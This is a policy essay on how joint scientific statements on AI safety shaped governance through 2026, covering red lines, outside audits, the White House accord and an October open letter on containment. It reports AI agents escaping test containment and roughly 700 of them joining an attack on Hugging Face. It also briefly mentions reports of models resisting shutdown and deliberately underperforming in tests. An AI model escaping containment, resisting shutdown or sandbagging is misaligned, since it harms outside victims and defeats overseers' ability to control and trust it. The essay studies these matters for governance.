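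Counting staff would produce yet another figure. Suppose a company spends $300 million a year on researchers' salaries and $600 million on computing, and its safety teams receive 20 per cent of the salaries but use 5 per cent of the computing. They cost $60 million plus $30 million, or 10 per cent of the total, but the company could truthfully advertise 20 per cent. Headcount will become an even poorer measure as AI does more of the research. Unless companies publish accounts that separate safety from other research, outsiders can't tell how far any of them is from spending a third on safety.

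### Red lines and the end-of-2026 deadline

The demand for red lines has the best-documented influence of the four. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, organisers from The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and CHAI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at first, and the totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations.

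An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, presents the call as a response to a growing consensus. Its evidence includes the IDAIS red lines, the first Singapore Consensus, a public consultation and a poll. Many of the same people were also involved. Of the nine people who had a part in five or more of the eight joint texts, at least eight signed the call, according to its main page and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. So the campaign drew on the dialogues, though its organisers might have started it without them.

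Some signatories build the systems in question. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed as an organisation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit either company.

The organisers suggested a much broader list than Beijing's five lines, though they don't ask anyone to endorse particular items. Their examples include bans on AI-generated child abuse material, mass surveillance, and systems that impersonate humans. Child-protection groups such as ChildSafeNet and the Safe AI for Children Alliance signed, but the second Singapore report had no contributors from such groups.

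The article on the OECD's website also tries to clarify the vaguest Beijing line, the one against AI that "unduly" increases its power. It suggests forbidding any action that gives a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Testers would then not have to decide how much power a system deserves, but "substantially" is no more exact than "unduly", and an agent that installs a useful program for its owner might cross the line. The article concedes that developers of current language models probably can't prove that their systems will comply with any such line, but it takes this as a reason to build AI differently rather than relax the rule.

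Governments have not come close to the deadline. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (21 September 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission wrote that AI must remain under human control. They wanted UN members to "explore creating" an institution, similar to the body proposed in Venice, that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This wording does not commit any country to creating the institution. The leaders did not name any red lines, and neither the United States nor China was among the 20 countries. They gave recent cases of AI breaking into real systems as their reason to act, and mentioned warnings from "leading scientists and executives" without citing a joint statement.

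Three days later, two of the groups behind the Global Call joined AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety alongside diplomatic events, in a new appeal. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) recalls the 31 December deadline for an agreement and urges governments to "open negotiations", so negotiations had evidently not begun. The groups' first priority was limiting recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI. This was also the subject of the first of the Beijing lines. They said companies still "set, measure, and judge" their own limits on it. Governments had three months left to negotiate an agreement, and in early December there was no sign of one.

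### Access for outside testers

Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have legally enforceable on-site access from the start of development. Most of the access developers have since granted is voluntary. According to Brookings, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to evaluate their models before release, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and doesn't mention testing.

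*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge how demanding the evaluations are.

Governments can also take access away. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

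Anthropic and OpenAI have since let independent evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a similar arrangement with four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

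More than 200 experts had signed a letter on the minimum conditions for such arrangements. AI Safety Connect cites the letter in support of a stricter rule, under which auditors set the scope of their own tests and publish independently. OpenAI's agreed scopes don't meet that rule. These arrangements are close to the on-site auditing proposed in *Science*, but they seem as likely to be modeled on financial supervision as on the paper, since Anthropic compared its evaluators to bank examiners.

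### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company would set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a committee of its board evaluate the reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

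Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But to police each other, the companies would need to see each other's audit findings, and each auditor reports only to the board of the company it audits. Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

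Internal controls also depend on managers listening to staff. Duball cites a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. A board committee might have heard those concerns sooner, and that is the best argument for that part of the accord.

The accord meets the scientists' demand for independent audits, but only in a weak form. It came after the joint statements, but Duball attributes the pressure behind it to security incidents and to developers' own calls for a slower pace.

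### The October letter and LeCun's objection

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face discovered and contained the July break-in, and notified law enforcement, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests. This exposes a weakness in the earlier demand that developers report incidents, because a developer can only report what it has noticed. A reporting system therefore also needs to accept reports from victims and match them with what laboratories were running at the time.

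The open letter of 13 October dealt with this kind of failure. Its signatories, from 34 countries, made three recommendations:

- Organisations should at once adopt much stronger containment for models capable of cyberattacks, and at first keep them disconnected from the internet.
- An international body should set best practices for models that do need to go online, and keep a record of containment failures.
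- Organisations must report such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The letter proposed a body that would write standards and keep records, but the signatories gave it no power to punish a company that ignored the standards. Two news reports overstated its proposed powers. Reuters described it as a body to "enforce" standards, and Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, an article for the Canadian news site BetaKit, called it a regulator.

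One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the scientists drafted the letter because they were worried about models breaking containment during tests, and that they first talked to people in both AI and computer security. Bengio, Hinton and Jeff Clune signed the letter and also co-wrote the *Science* paper. But many of the other signatories work in computer security, as few people in the earlier groups did.

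Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. He is right about a good part of this, since if OpenAI had disconnected its test machines from the internet, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do. The letter's signatories acknowledge that one can see the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

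But while a weak barrier explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why about 700 of them joined an attack on a company that wasn't their target. Disconnection also won't work for agents that customers buy to work online. Their safety depends partly on predicting what they will try to do, and the signatories wrote that our ability to predict this is limited.

LeCun's objection applies much more to existential risk than to incident reporting. Aviation authorities want reports of a cracked wing even though it is an engineering failure, because other aircraft may have the same crack. Someone who agrees with LeCun entirely could still support all three recommendations.

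No such international body exists yet. Shortly before the letter, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release and to collect incident reports. Two weeks after the letter, Singapore's prime minister proposed his reporting pilot. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, however, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

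California has gone further than these proposals. Its law SB 53 provides for public reporting in four categories of risk, and Brookings notes that these provisions draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. Participants in a July Brookings discussion also saw the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk in Chinese AI law. If they are right, scientists have influenced legislation most clearly through this report, a review of evidence that Bengio chairs, rather than through any of the eight joint statements.

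### Cooperation between rivals

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents could do 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks without leaking data. Singapore AISI reports that agents sometimes completed a task but still mishandled data. For example, an agent might answer a customer's question correctly but include another customer's address, which a test that checked only for a correct answer would count as a success.

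The test for leaked addresses is useful, but it is little evidence that rivals can work together, because Singapore and South Korea are on good terms. The subject was also easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues had worried about joint evaluations that draw out dangerous abilities, which this test doesn't do. Singapore's institute offers the test and the second Singapore Consensus among the same resources, so they are products of the same policy, but that doesn't show that one led to the other.

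The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought rivals together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states took part alongside companies, scientists and civil society, which Brookings describes as a first for an AI forum. Some people at a Brookings discussion saw it as poorer countries' first real chance to shape the rules, while others found the talk abstract. The United States sent an adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

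The dialogue came from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, so it doesn't count as a response to the scientists. They did influence its content, because the report of the panel Bengio co-chairs informed the session, but the UN appointed him to that role.

The United States and China have agreed more in statements than in practical cooperation. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is a red line, though not one of the five proposed in Beijing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects later Chinese statements. In July 2026 Xi spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". In September China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned that self-improving AI might outrun human control, and covered reports of models resisting shutdown or deliberately underperforming in tests.

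The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for limits on advanced AI and selected encouraging quotations for its collection, so the collection can't show what Chinese officials think on balance. The warnings it quotes resemble the 2025 Shanghai statement. Singer and colleagues had found that earlier international meetings and publications helped make AI safety respectable in Beijing, which is better evidence of influence than the resemblance.

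China and the United States have each been gathering partners. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, none of them Western according to the Brookings discussion. Twenty-four parties have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. That problem would fit the idea of an area of mutual interest well, since neither country can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

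### Present harms compared with extreme risks

On the whole, laws have done more about present harms, while national leaders have paid more attention to extreme risks, at least since the summer of 2026. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Duball writes that US state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions. On extreme risks, the White House accord and the US early-access scheme are voluntary, and the leaders' September call contains only requests. California's SB 53 is the main binding law on extreme risks among the measures described here.

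Results for present harms have been very uneven, with the most progress on child safety. In June 2026 the G7 leaders committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material and to age-appropriate chatbots for children. The second Singapore report, which has its own list on child safety, came out a month later, so it can't have prompted these commitments. There has been less progress on discrimination, which also got less attention in the joint statements. The EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, by 16 months.

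The joint statements deserve little credit for the laws on present harms, since most of those laws were not among their demands. The economics of public goods is a better explanation. A state can protect its own citizens from biased software without waiting for other states, but it gains much less by forbidding AI to copy itself until China and the United States do the same.
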